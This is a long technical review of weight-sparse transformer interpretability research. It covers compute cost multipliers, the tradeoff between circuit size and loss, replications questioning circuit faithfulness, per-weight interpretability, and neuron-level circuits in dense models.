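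Some of this compute looks avoidable. Gao and colleagues say that removing weights gradually helps training substantially, but they also reached a similar final loss with schedules that remove most weights within the first few steps. Wu and colleagues keep sparsity constant from the start. They periodically delete the smallest weights and add new connections at random, which doesn't require gradients for the zeros. They report that using gradients to choose the new connections performs similarly but takes nearly twice the compute. However, their experiments stop at 93.75% sparsity, where there are 16 possible positions for each weight kept. At 99.9% there are 1,000, and random search might work much less well.

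### What newer kernels achieve

Engineers have made progress on scattered zeros, but mostly for much milder sparsity and for inference. In *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present their kernel as the first to beat ordinary dense multiplication on modern GPUs at around 50% sparsity. It stores most of the nonzero weights in the 2:4 pattern, moves the surplus (about 18%) into empty slots nearby, and handles the remaining 1% or less separately. They tested it at sparsities of 50% to 70% and on text generation from finished models. They note that many kernels for matrices with over 99% zeros were designed for scientific computing.

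At higher sparsity, the gains depend heavily on where the nonzero weights are. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) reports tests on a layer from a Llama model with a billion parameters. The layer had a sparse part, with 5% of its weights nonzero, and a small dense part, which limits the speedup. Scattering the nonzero weights brought "prohibitive compute overhead". Confining them to 16-by-16 blocks made the layer 1.49 times as fast as a dense one, and 64-by-64 blocks made it 2.33 times as fast. But blocks this large would undermine the interpretability case for sparsity, since a neuron with any connection in a 64-by-64 block can have 64 of them.

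Activation sparsity has similar problems. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models in which over 99% of activations in the feed-forward layers were zero, and wrote kernels to exploit this. The models ran up to 20.5% faster and trained up to 21.9% faster. One of the three weight matrices in each feed-forward layer must still run in full to determine which neurons are active. Even so, skipping nearly all the work in the other two should roughly double the speed if these layers account for 80% of the operations, as Cetin and colleagues say they do in larger models.

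None of these kernels addresses training with 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero, so how fast that could be made remains an open question.

### What the figure of 100 to 1,000 means

The figure of 100 to 1,000 appears in a short paragraph on limitations and covers both training and inference. Gao and colleagues give no derivation. They don't list matched pairs of models, provide a dense reference curve, or state whether they counted nominal or executed operations.

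Multiplications by zero could account for the whole range of 100 to 1,000 times. Suppose a sparse model is exactly as capable as a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights, after training on the same number of tokens. If the hardware multiplies every zero, the sparse model needs 1,000 times the compute when 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and 100 times when 1 in 100 is. Gao and colleagues give the same range for training and inference, which fits this explanation, because multiplications by zero affect both, whereas dense gradients and gradual thinning affect only training.

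If so, most of the extra compute comes from a mismatch with the hardware, and sparsity itself adds little when only useful operations are counted. If they instead counted nominal operations, a sparse model would need 100 to 1,000 times as many useful operations as a dense one, and the sparsest models would execute 100,000 to a million times as many in total. This second reading is hard to reconcile with the results of Frantar and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues, who generally found lower losses in sparse models than in dense ones with the same number of nonzero weights. But neither group trained models as sparse as these.

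The share of the compute figure due to poor optimisation is harder to estimate. Gao and colleagues report that many neurons die, or stop contributing, during training, and suspect that their method explores the possible arrangements of nonzero weights inefficiently. They don't measure how much compute either problem adds. They also used very small attention heads because these seemed easier to interpret, even though the hardware runs them less efficiently.

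The researchers see plenty of room for improvement. Reinitialising dead neurons could make training more efficient. The choice of which weights to keep could be approximate or spread over many steps, which would reduce the need for dense gradients. A simpler optimiser could store fewer running averages. They are also interested in weight-sparse mixture-of-experts models, where the computer could skip whole experts. Early in the project, they decided not to rebuild their code around sparse kernels because doing so would have slowed their research, so the compute figure describes a system that nobody had seriously optimised for speed.

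Gao and colleagues consider these engineering problems tractable but still expect that training interpretable frontier models this way will be infeasible. The two views are compatible because even a tenfold improvement, which would be a major achievement, would leave a multiplier of 10 to 100.

### Why another study found a saving

Taken at face value, the 8- to 10-fold saving that Wu and colleagues report differs from Gao and colleagues' estimate by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 10,000.

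Much of the saving depends on text being scarce. Wu and colleagues' dense model has twice as many parameters as its training data has unique tokens, and sparse models benefit from repeated text for longer. The fitted constant for how slowly repeated text loses its value rises from 4.4 for dense models to about 6.9 at 50% sparsity. Gao and colleagues had a data set of 35 billion tokens, and the models in their frontier plot have at most 15 million nonzero weights, so text was not scarce in their experiments.

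We can remove the effect of repetition, because Wu and colleagues also fitted a law to runs that saw each token only once. In that law, sparsity $S$ multiplies the model-size term of the loss by

$$F(S) = (1-S)^{\epsilon} + P S^{\mu}$$

with $\epsilon = -0.0097$, $P = -0.273$ and $\mu = 0.847$. The exponents for model size and data are both $\alpha = 0.327$. If each model has the best size for its compute budget, solving for equal loss gives

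$$m_{\text{nominal}} = F(S)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad m_{\text{executed}} = \frac{F(S)^{1/\alpha}}{1-S}$$

| Sparsity | Nominal multiplier | Executed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.57 | 1.4 |
| 93.75%, the highest tested | 0.45 | 7.2 |
| 99.9%, extrapolated | 0.50 | 500 |

With fresh text, the nominal saving at 60% sparsity falls from eightfold to less than twofold, and the sparse model already uses more compute than the dense one if executed operations are counted. At 99.9% sparsity, the executed multiplier of 500 falls within the range that Gao and colleagues give. This doesn't independently confirm their range, because the extrapolation goes far beyond the data and almost all of the 500 comes from dividing by 0.001, so any nominal multiplier between 0.1 and 1 would have landed in the range. But it does show that an eightfold saving at 60% sparsity, with repeated text and nominal accounting,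 is compatible with a several-hundredfold increase in compute at 99.9%, with plentiful text and executed zeros.

The size of the saving is fairly uncertain. Wu and colleagues calculated it from their fitted law rather than by training a matched pair of models at the predicted optimum. When they refitted the law, leaving out one sparsity level each time, the saving ranged from 7-fold to 11-fold. Their largest models had 7.68 billion total parameters, whereas the optimal dense model they predict for 130 billion unique tokens has 320 billion. They also acknowledge that existing hardware may not deliver the nominal savings.

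### Costs outside the multiplier

A compute multiplier covers training the model and sometimes running it, but not the work of explaining it. To find circuits, Gao and colleagues pruned each model with an optimisation that searches for the smallest set of parts that can still do a task. The result depends on settings that are hard to choose, so they repeated the search 256 times for each model and task, which makes 5,120 pruning runs per model across all 20 tasks. They then spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they explained by hand.

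Tuning also adds compute, because every experiment included runs at several learning rates. Using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one takes still more compute, because training then includes extra passes that run partly through each model.

Adding these costs wouldn't necessarily make sparse models look worse. Gao and colleagues had to prune the dense models too, and the larger circuits they found in them would presumably take people much longer to explain. If the aim is to understand a model rather than just to train one, the relevant comparison is the total cost of reaching the same level of understanding with sparse and dense models, which nobody has yet measured.

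## What does the frontier between circuit size and loss show?

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (released November 2025, presented at ICML 2026) measured capability and interpretability together by plotting loss against circuit size for a series of weight-sparse models. A lower loss means the model predicts text better. A circuit is a part of the model that can still perform a particular task after researchers switch off everything else, and its size is its number of connections. A model is on the frontier if no other model has a lower loss without larger circuits, or smaller circuits without a higher loss.

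### Training a model with mostly zero weights

The models are small transformers built much like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Most have 8 layers, a width of 2,048, and a context of 256 tokens, so they can use only a little of the preceding code. Width is the number of channels in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. The models train on 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by two larger OpenAI models. Of these tokens, 10 billion come from deliberately simple, repetitive code. Gao and colleagues hoped the simple code would make interesting circuits appear in smaller models, but they didn't test whether it does.

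After every update, Gao and colleagues zero all but the largest weights, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. As that fraction falls from 100% to its final value, the learning rate rises in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, so it doubles each time L0 falls to a quarter of its value. Lowering the fraction gradually brought no benefit without this adjustment. They also tried a smoother method, which penalises an estimate of L0 instead of zeroing weights directly. In a toy language-modelling test, the smoother method had slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

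The models' losses partly reflect a dense table with an entry for every pair of tokens, which adjusts each prediction based on the latest token alone. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens often follow each other. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has 4.2 million entries, more than four times the L0 of the smallest models, so the reported L0 evidently excludes it.

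The other choice is to keep at least four nonzero values in every neuron, which makes neurons less likely to die. This rule raised the loss and had an unclear effect on interpretability, and the researchers aren't sure they would use it again. Some of the measured drop in capability may therefore be avoidable without new methods.

### Measuring the size of a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a line of Python. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the code defines a variable as either a set or a string, and the model has to follow the variable's name with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

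A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one channel in an attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier tokens), or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

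To find a circuit, they attach a switch to every node and train the switches. Each switch is on or off depending on the sign of a number that training adjusts. A hard switch gives no useful gradient, since a small change in the number usually has no effect, so the researchers substitute the gradient of a smooth curve. They minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes kept}$$

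where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. They then adjust the number of nodes until the circuit's loss on the task is 0.15 nats. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right token, compared with 50% for a guess between the two options.

The same switches apply to every prompt and every token position, so the search can't use a different circuit for each example. Switching a node off means fixing its activation at its average over the training text, which is called mean ablation. Activation patching, a common alternative, replaces the activation with the one from a paired prompt that has the other answer. Gao and colleagues found it easier to get good scores with patching, but the circuits were unsatisfying because patching doesn't reveal any computation that both prompts share. In the set-or-string task, for example, both prompts use the same variable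 name, so patching doesn't reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final token.

The interpretability score is the geometric mean of the number of edges $e_t$ in the circuit for each task:

$$S = \left(e_1 \times e_2 \times \cdots \times e_{20}\right)^{1/20}$$

A lower score is better. Halving the circuit for any one task lowers the score by about 3.4%, regardless of that circuit's size, so one very large circuit can't dominate the result.

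The search penalises nodes but the score counts edges, so part of the sparse model's advantage over the dense one is built into the metric. Fifty neurons that all read the same 50 channels have 2,500 edges in a dense model but could have as few as 50 in a sparse one. Counting edges is reasonable if a reader has to trace every edge, but a circuit with a sixteenth as many edges doesn't necessarily have a sixteenth as many neurons to understand.

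A small circuit would also mean little if the full model didn't use it. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit from the network, performance on the task fell severely, so the circuits do contain parts that the model needs. However, a replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that the circuits sometimes misrepresent how the full model works.

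### A circuit with nine edges

The clearest example is the circuit for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes how it works. The model's initial token representations mark opening double quotes in one residual channel and opening single quotes in another. Two neurons in the earliest layer convert these marks into a quote detector, which is positive for either kind of quote, and a quote classifier, which is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. When the string is about to end, an attention head in a later layer finds the token where the quote detector is strong and copies the classifier's value from it. The model then closes the string with a double quote if that value is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

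This description treats the attention head's query, the signal that determines what the head attends to, as a constant. Gao and colleagues checked this by replacing the query with a fixed value across all the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant therefore accounts for about 82% of the query's effect on the loss, and the rest presumably comes from text unlike the task.

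The circuit is also fairly isolated. Only 41 edges connect its four central parts (two neurons and two attention channels) to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could understand this circuit from the weights alone, without examples of the task. They are less optimistic about the other two circuits they explained by hand.

| Task | Parts in the main explanation | Edges joining those parts to the rest of the model |
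|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 |
| Counting nested brackets | 6 | 283 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 |

The bracket-counting row excludes another 59 attention channels and neurons, with 1,217 edges between them, that the researchers left out of their explanation. They still understood the circuit well enough to predict a mistake. The circuit counts every opening bracket in the preceding text, so when they put an unmatched one in a code comment, the model closed a simple list as though it were nested.

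These circuits are unusually simple. Gao and colleagues chose the three tasks for their apparent simplicity and removed leftover nodes by hand. The frontier plot's scale for average circuit size runs from about 500 to 4,000 edges, so a typical circuit there has tens or hundreds of times as many edges as the string-closing one. The string-closing circuit also comes from a model that isn't in the plot. According to *circuit sparsity*, the documentation for the released code, it is an older model with 118 million total parameters, trained with a method that handled several values of L0 at once. The other two circuits come from a model with 475 million total parameters. Nobody has shown that a person could understand a circuit with 2,000 edges in close to the one researcher-day that each of these took.

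### Sixteen times fewer edges at the same loss

The 16-fold difference in circuit size mentioned earlier comes from one dense model and one sparse model. Gao and colleagues pruned both to a range of target losses, because a result at 0.15 nats alone might depend on the choice of threshold. The plotted scale runs from 0.5 nats (a probability of about 61% on the right token) down to 0.002 nats (99.8%). More accurate circuits needed more edges in both models, but the ratio stayed at roughly 16 throughout.

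The consistency across target losses is reassuring, but circuit size depends on the search as well as the model. When the researchers selected nodes by a simple gradient-based estimate of their importance instead of their learned search, the circuits were much larger at every target loss. If the learned search works less well on dense models, perhaps because more of the parts interact, some of the 16-fold difference reflects the search. The researchers retuned the search's settings for every combination of model and task, which makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

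Gao and colleagues don't report how much compute either model used, so we can't attribute the 16-fold reduction to any particular compute multiplier, including their general figure of 100 to 1,000.

### What moves a model along the frontier, and what moves the frontier

The frontier plot covers many more models, with an L0 of 0.9, 1.9, 3.7, 7.4 or 14.8 million and roughly 10 million to 1 billion total parameters. Gao and colleagues varied the total by widening the models while keeping the number of layers fixed, so the plot doesn't show the effect of adding layers.

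Lowering L0 with the total parameter count fixed shrinks the circuits but raises the loss, which moves a model along the frontier, trading capability for interpretability. Raising the total parameter count with L0 fixed shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss, which moves the frontier.

Gao and colleagues attribute the second result to the extra positions in which a wider model can place its nonzero weights. A wider model can reproduce any narrower one with the same L0 by leaving the extra neurons unconnected, and it also has many arrangements that the narrower one lacks. The number of bits needed to specify which $L_0$ of $N$ weights are nonzero is approximately

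$$L_0 \log_2\!\left(\frac{eN}{L_0}\right)$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. The table applies this to an L0 of 0.9 million, using the five model sizes that Gao and colleagues list in a related plot.

| Total parameters | Total weights per nonzero weight | Placement bits per nonzero weight | Executed operations per token, relative to the smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 million | 8 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 29.7 million | 32 | 6.4 | 4 |
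| 118.8 million | 128 | 8.4 | 16 |
| 475.1 million | 512 | 10.4 | 64 |
| 1,900.5 million | 2,048 | 12.4 | 256 |

Each fourfold increase in total parameters adds only two bits of choice about where to place each nonzero weight, but it quadruples the work for hardware that multiplies by every zero. If loss improves roughly in line with this freedom of placement, each further reduction in loss from widening takes more computation than the last. The bits only count possible arrangements, though, and training may not find the good ones, so a better training method could reach a lower loss at the same width.

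Greater freedom in placing nonzero weights explains why a wider model can have a lower loss, but not why its circuits are smaller, since training doesn't reward small circuits. A more likely reason for the smaller circuits is that the same number of nonzero weights is spread over more neurons. Doubling the width at fixed L0 halves the average number of connections per neuron, so each neuron has less opportunity to take part in several unrelated computations. The researchers also mention this effect, but they ran no experiment to separate it from the freedom of placement.

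Activation sparsity is the third control. Making activations sparser helps at first, but past some point it produces models that are worse than others on both loss and circuit size. Weight sparsity by itself also makes activations somewhat sparser. Gao and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the residual stream, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, and found that it rose when they lowered L0 or widened the model. They also found that weight-sparse models could have more active neurons before their features became polysemantic. So a designer who already uses weight sparsity probably has less to gain from strictly limiting activations.

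### Reading the frontier as a price

A frontier measures the tradeoff between interpretability and capability in two ways. It shows how much a model's loss rises when its circuits are made half as large at a fixed total size, and how much wider the model must be to halve circuit size without increasing loss.

In an invented example, a model has a loss of 1.00 nats and circuits of 2,000 edges. Lowering L0 without changing the total parameter count halves the circuits to 1,000 edges but raises the loss to 1.05. A model with four times as many total parameters and a suitable L0 has circuits of 1,000 edges and a loss of 1.00. Halving the circuits without raising the loss therefore takes four times as many parameters. It also takes roughly four times as much compute if both models train on the same number of tokens and the hardware doesn't skip multiplications by zero.

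The second form is convenient because it gives a compute ratio without a dense reference curve. But it compares two sparse models, so it measures the extra compute needed for more interpretability, not the extra compute a sparse model needs compared with a dense one.

Gao and colleagues don't state either number, and their plot supports only a rough estimate of the first. The loss scale runs from about 0.9 to 1.3 nats, and the circuit scale covers three halvings, from 4,096 edges to 512. If models of one size spanned the whole plotted area, each halving would raise the loss by about 0.13 nats on average. The actual increase could be quite different, and it probably varies along the frontier.

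A gap of that size would take much more compute to close. Suppose the loss rises from 0.90 to 1.03 and $g$ is 0.15, its value in the fit for ordinary text. The multiplier formula from earlier then gives about 2.5 with a floor of zero and about 6.5 with a floor of 0.5. These numbers are only illustrative because nobody has published the floor or the exponent for this Python data. A floor of zero gives the smallest multiplier, and any real unpredictability in the code would make it larger.

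### Why longer training doesn't solve the problem

Training for longer is the simplest way to recover lost capability in a dense model, but it works less well in a sparse one because it also tends to enlarge the circuits. At the training lengths Gao and colleagues used, extra tokens generally didn't improve the frontier.

The cost multiplier requires only that the sparse model match the dense model's loss. A team could achieve that by training the sparse model for longer, but its circuits would probably grow. To lower the loss while keeping the circuits small, the team would also have to widen the model, which increases the compute per token on hardware that doesn't skip zeros. A multiplier measured only at equal loss could therefore understate the compute needed for a given level of interpretability. Researchers would do better to report the sparse model's circuit size alongside the multiplier.

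It isn't clear why more training enlarges the circuits. The models may learn additional special cases, which would mean there is more to understand. They may instead spread existing computations over more nodes, which would mean the method failed to keep computations separate. Circuit size alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Where the measurements stop

Gao and colleagues warn that numbers from different plots are difficult to compare because many of the experiments used slightly different settings. Some of the smaller experiments trained only on the 10 billion tokens of simple code, which can change the loss even if the architecture is identical. So comparisons within one plot are safer, and we can't place the 16-fold pair on the frontier plot or use the separate tests of training methods to estimate how far the frontier would move.

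The trend in the frontier plot looks encouraging. OpenAI suggests in its summary that larger models could be both capable and interpretable, but says the results don't guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems. The researchers are more cautious in the paper's abstract, where they say that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while preserving interpretability is an unsolved challenge. They give no measurements of how interpretability deteriorates beyond that point, so we don't know whether it declines gradually or abruptly.

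Model size may be one reason for the difficulty. More capable models need more nonzero weights, but raising that number (L0) alone makes circuits larger, so the total number of weights has to rise too. At the upper end of the plotted range, a model has 14.8 million nonzero weights out of 1 billion, or about 1 in 70. At a ratio of 1 in 1,000, the same L0 would require about 15 billion total weights, and an L0 of 100 million would require 100 billion. The current training method would have to store and update all of them.

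## Does the result hold under other measures of interpretability?

Along the frontier, smaller circuits come with lower capability. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether small circuits make a model easier to understand. Researchers have since tested whether the circuits reflect what the full model does, whether individual weights have simple descriptions, and whether dense models are as hard to interpret as was assumed in the comparison.

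### Do the circuits show what the full model does?

Jacob Drori repeated the main experiment and described it in a February 2026 forum post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. He trained four two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of stories in simple English.

| Width | Fraction of weights nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | All (dense) | 1.4 million |
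| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

Drori pruned each model on three tasks. In the first, the model continues a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". In the second, the prompt contains two names and the model chooses "him" or "her" to match the first one. In the third, it ends a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, this was true of only two of the three sparse models, and the difference was smaller. The original result therefore mostly replicates in English and with circuit size measured in nodes instead of edges, although he didn't match the models' sizes and gives no pretraining losses for them.

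He then looked for differences between the circuits and the models they came from, and found four kinds.

The first came from a nonsense task, in which he changed the right answers in the pronoun task to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model trained on stories would write this, yet pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which is mildly reassuring. But if pruning can make a model appear to do something it never does, it can also give a wrong account of something the model does.

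Another pruned circuit leaves out a step. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has nothing to direct the head's attention, so the head averages over all the tokens equally. The circuit still gets the right answer because the only nodes left for the head to read activate strongly on names and weakly on all other tokens.

Nodes also had different meanings in the pruned circuit and the full model. One node distinguishes questions from statements in the circuit, but its activation in the full model doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question.

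The last difference appeared on prompts that weren't used in pruning. Drori pruned the model on the two-name task using only prompts in which the names had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second name's gender. The full model must have been matching the first name, since it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 even when both names had the same gender. He ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of them gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they had chosen the opposite gender to the second name.

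Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but says his results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. They do bear on the 16-fold difference in circuit size, because it was measured by pruning a sparse and a dense model. The ratio could still hold if pruning is equally misleading in both. A nonsense-task result for his dense model would have been a useful test of this, but he doesn't give one.

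### How pruning can flatter a circuit

Part of the problem comes from normalisation, which rescales a model's activations to a standard size before the final prediction. Suppose the full model's activations have size 50, with a component of 5 towards the right answer. A circuit that reduces that component to 0.5 and the overall size to 1 will favour the right answer five times as strongly after rescaling, even though it keeps only a tenth of the original signal.

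When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, circuits became much larger at the same task loss. The new circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the width-3,072 model but worse in the width-1,024 model, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues help their circuits in a similar way by fitting a scale and a shift to the final outputs after pruning, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

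Gao and colleagues had also warned that their test of faithfulness was incomplete. A stricter standard, causal scrubbing, has two requirements. If an explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping them shouldn't affect performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's value with one from any other text shouldn't affect performance either. Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully meet this standard. The circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks. The researchers tested a weaker version of the second by fixing irrelevant nodes at their average values, after finding in early experiments that random replacement was a much harder test to pass.

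They defended averages by arguing that an unnatural activation should hurt a circuit much more often than it helps, so the method probably understates interpretability. The nonsense task is evidence against this, because a search can find the rare combinations that help. However, Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. He thinks averages might have been more faithful, but would have needed about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. So we can't tell from his experiments how often the original circuits are misleading.

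The original team also checked that removing a circuit ruins the full model's performance, but this check can't rule out these errors. The nodes that respond to names in the pronoun circuit are probably essential in the full model too, yet the circuit still omits the attention step. Using a circuit to correctly predict the full model's mistakes, as with the bracket-counting circuit, gives better support, but the frontier plot relies on many circuits that nobody has examined this closely.

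A commenter on the post, who appears to have worked on the original experiments, called the evidence about changed nodes "very crisp" but was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, because "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". Another commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to switch off, so that a circuit couldn't depend on one convenient combination. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* had already found sensitivity to such choices in three circuits from earlier research.

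### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights instead of circuits. They remove one nonzero weight, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and show these to a language model. The language model then writes 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters, each a short Python function that returns true or false for every token.

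Two checks determine whether a description is right. Let $A$ be the loss of the intact model and $B$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. Let $B_f$ be the loss when the weight is restored only where the description $f$ is true, and $B_{\neg f}$ the loss when it is restored only where $f$ is false. Then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{B - B_f}{B - A}, \qquad \text{inverse} = \frac{B - B_{\neg f}}{B - A}$$

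A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. For one weight in the sparse Python model, the description "the token is `import` or `from`" has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A weight passes if its best description has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and is true on no more than half of the tokens. A random description that is true on half of the tokens would fail because it would score about 0.5 on both measures.

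Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested a sparse model released by the original team, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample of text | Ten new samples, robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
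| Sparse, SimpleStories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, SimpleStories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The robust rate counts a weight only if its average score over ten new samples is above the threshold and clearly distinguishable from noise. A workshop version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures match the middle column, so the two versions appear to differ only in how strict the test is. The abstract of the longer paper gives a different range for sparse models, 12–31%, which matches none of the columns.

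Sparse models do better in every column, but the size of their advantage depends heavily on the test. On SimpleStories, the sparse model's rate is 1.6 times the dense model's in the first column, 1.9 times in the second and 6.4 times in the third. The last ratio is imprecise, since moving both rates by one standard error gives anything from 4 to 12.

Some of the gap may arise because a single weight is the wrong unit for a dense model, which can spread one simple job over hundreds of weights, each with too small an effect to measure reliably. Few of the dense models' weights changed the loss by even 0.0001 nats. The sparse models had many such weights, and about a quarter of those passed the robust test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim partly answer this concern by grouping weights by their effect on the loss. The sparse models had higher pass rates within every group.

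The study doesn't show that the models are equally capable, which is a more serious problem for measuring capability cost. It reports losses for the two sparse models but not for the dense ones, so the rates could partly reflect how much each model has learned.

The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Most test for particular tokens, and even the longer ones rarely use more than two or three neighbouring tokens. One weight involved in closing strings scored −0.98 when descriptions could use only the current token, but 0.83 when they could use tokens up to eight positions back. A richer description language would probably raise the rates, perhaps by different amounts in sparse and dense models. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed some rates by about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

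Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that most parameters in the sparse models are interpretable if we count the zeros. This is true but not very informative, because the zeros do nothing. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest pass, then 99.15% of all weights count as interpretable, but 85% of the weights that affect the output remain unexplained.

### Restricting activations to two values

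A small circuit can still be hard to explain if the exact strength of each activation matters. To measure this, Gao and colleagues binarised their circuits by allowing each node only two values, $\ell$ and $r$:

$$\psi(x) = \begin{cases} \ell & \text{if } x < (\ell + r)/2 \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They chose the initial values for each node that did the least damage, then gradually replaced its ordinary activation with this step function during further training. Every circuit had the same task loss before the replacement, so a lower loss afterwards means less information was stored in the strength of the activations.

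The results were noisy, but widening a model at fixed L0 generally made its circuits easier to binarise. This agrees with the results for circuit size. Raising L0 at a fixed total size also made circuits easier to binarise, even though it makes them larger.

The capability-interpretability frontier depends on how we measure interpretability. Suppose two models have the same total number of weights. Model A has 1 million nonzero weights and circuits of 500 edges. Model B has 4 million nonzero weights, circuits of 1,500 edges and a lower loss. If we measure interpretability by edges, both can be on the frontier, because B is more capable but less interpretable. If we measure it by binarisation and the general trend holds, B is both more capable and more interpretable, so A isn't on the frontier. Lowering L0 raises the loss and makes circuits smaller, but it may also make activations harder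 to explain.

Gao and colleagues don't explain the reversal, which may partly reflect how the test works. Larger circuits have more nodes, and each node adds two adjustable values that training can use to repair the damage. Several on-off nodes can also represent a quantity together, as binary digits represent a number. In either case, a larger circuit could score better without being easier to understand.

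A node can fail the binarisation test and still be easy to understand. One node in the bracket-counting circuit takes three values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so reducing it to two values would lose information. Binarisation is therefore a weaker measure of understanding than it first appears, and so is counting edges.

### Are dense models easier to read than they looked?

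If better analysis makes ordinary dense models easier to understand, sparse training offers less benefit for the same cost.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model from Meta. Researchers often analyse such models with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express activations as a few features from a large dictionary, because they expect the model's own neurons to be too hard to read. Arora and colleagues compared the two approaches on subject-verb agreement, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones and fixed the others at their averages. They measured faithfulness as

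$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate node fixed at its average. About 200 neurons brought this close to 1, as good a result as sparse autoencoder features gave at a similar circuit size.

Two changes in method led to this result. Earlier comparisons used the output of each layer of neurons, which mixes the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. They then estimated each neuron's effect more accurately with RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as linear around the actual input.

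The first change can't reduce the 16-fold advantage of sparse models, because Gao and colleagues already counted individual neurons in both their models. The second might reduce it if RelP finds smaller circuits in their dense models than their learned search does, but nobody has reported trying this.

The neurons in the dense model can also be surprisingly readable. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with large effects and hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Strengthening or suppressing five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. But these 23 neurons don't fully explain the answer, and the researchers acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret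 easily.

Connections are a bigger obstacle. The agreement circuits needed roughly 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. Gao and colleagues described earlier circuits made from sparse autoencoder features as having thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Relative to those circuits, Arora and colleagues have reduced the number of nodes much more than the number of edges.

We can't directly compare the 100,000 edges in Llama with the few thousand or fewer in weight-sparse circuits. The Llama edges are estimated influences between neurons at particular positions in a sentence, and the count of 200 neurons leaves out the attention layers, which keep working normally. The models and tasks are also very different. Still, the result suggests that sparse training could help more with reading connections than with reading neurons. A forum note from the weight-sparsity project, *the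 difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, similarly says that weight sparsity guarantees interactions that are sparse and free of interference weights (connections that exist only because features overlap), though at a "terrible cost" in training.

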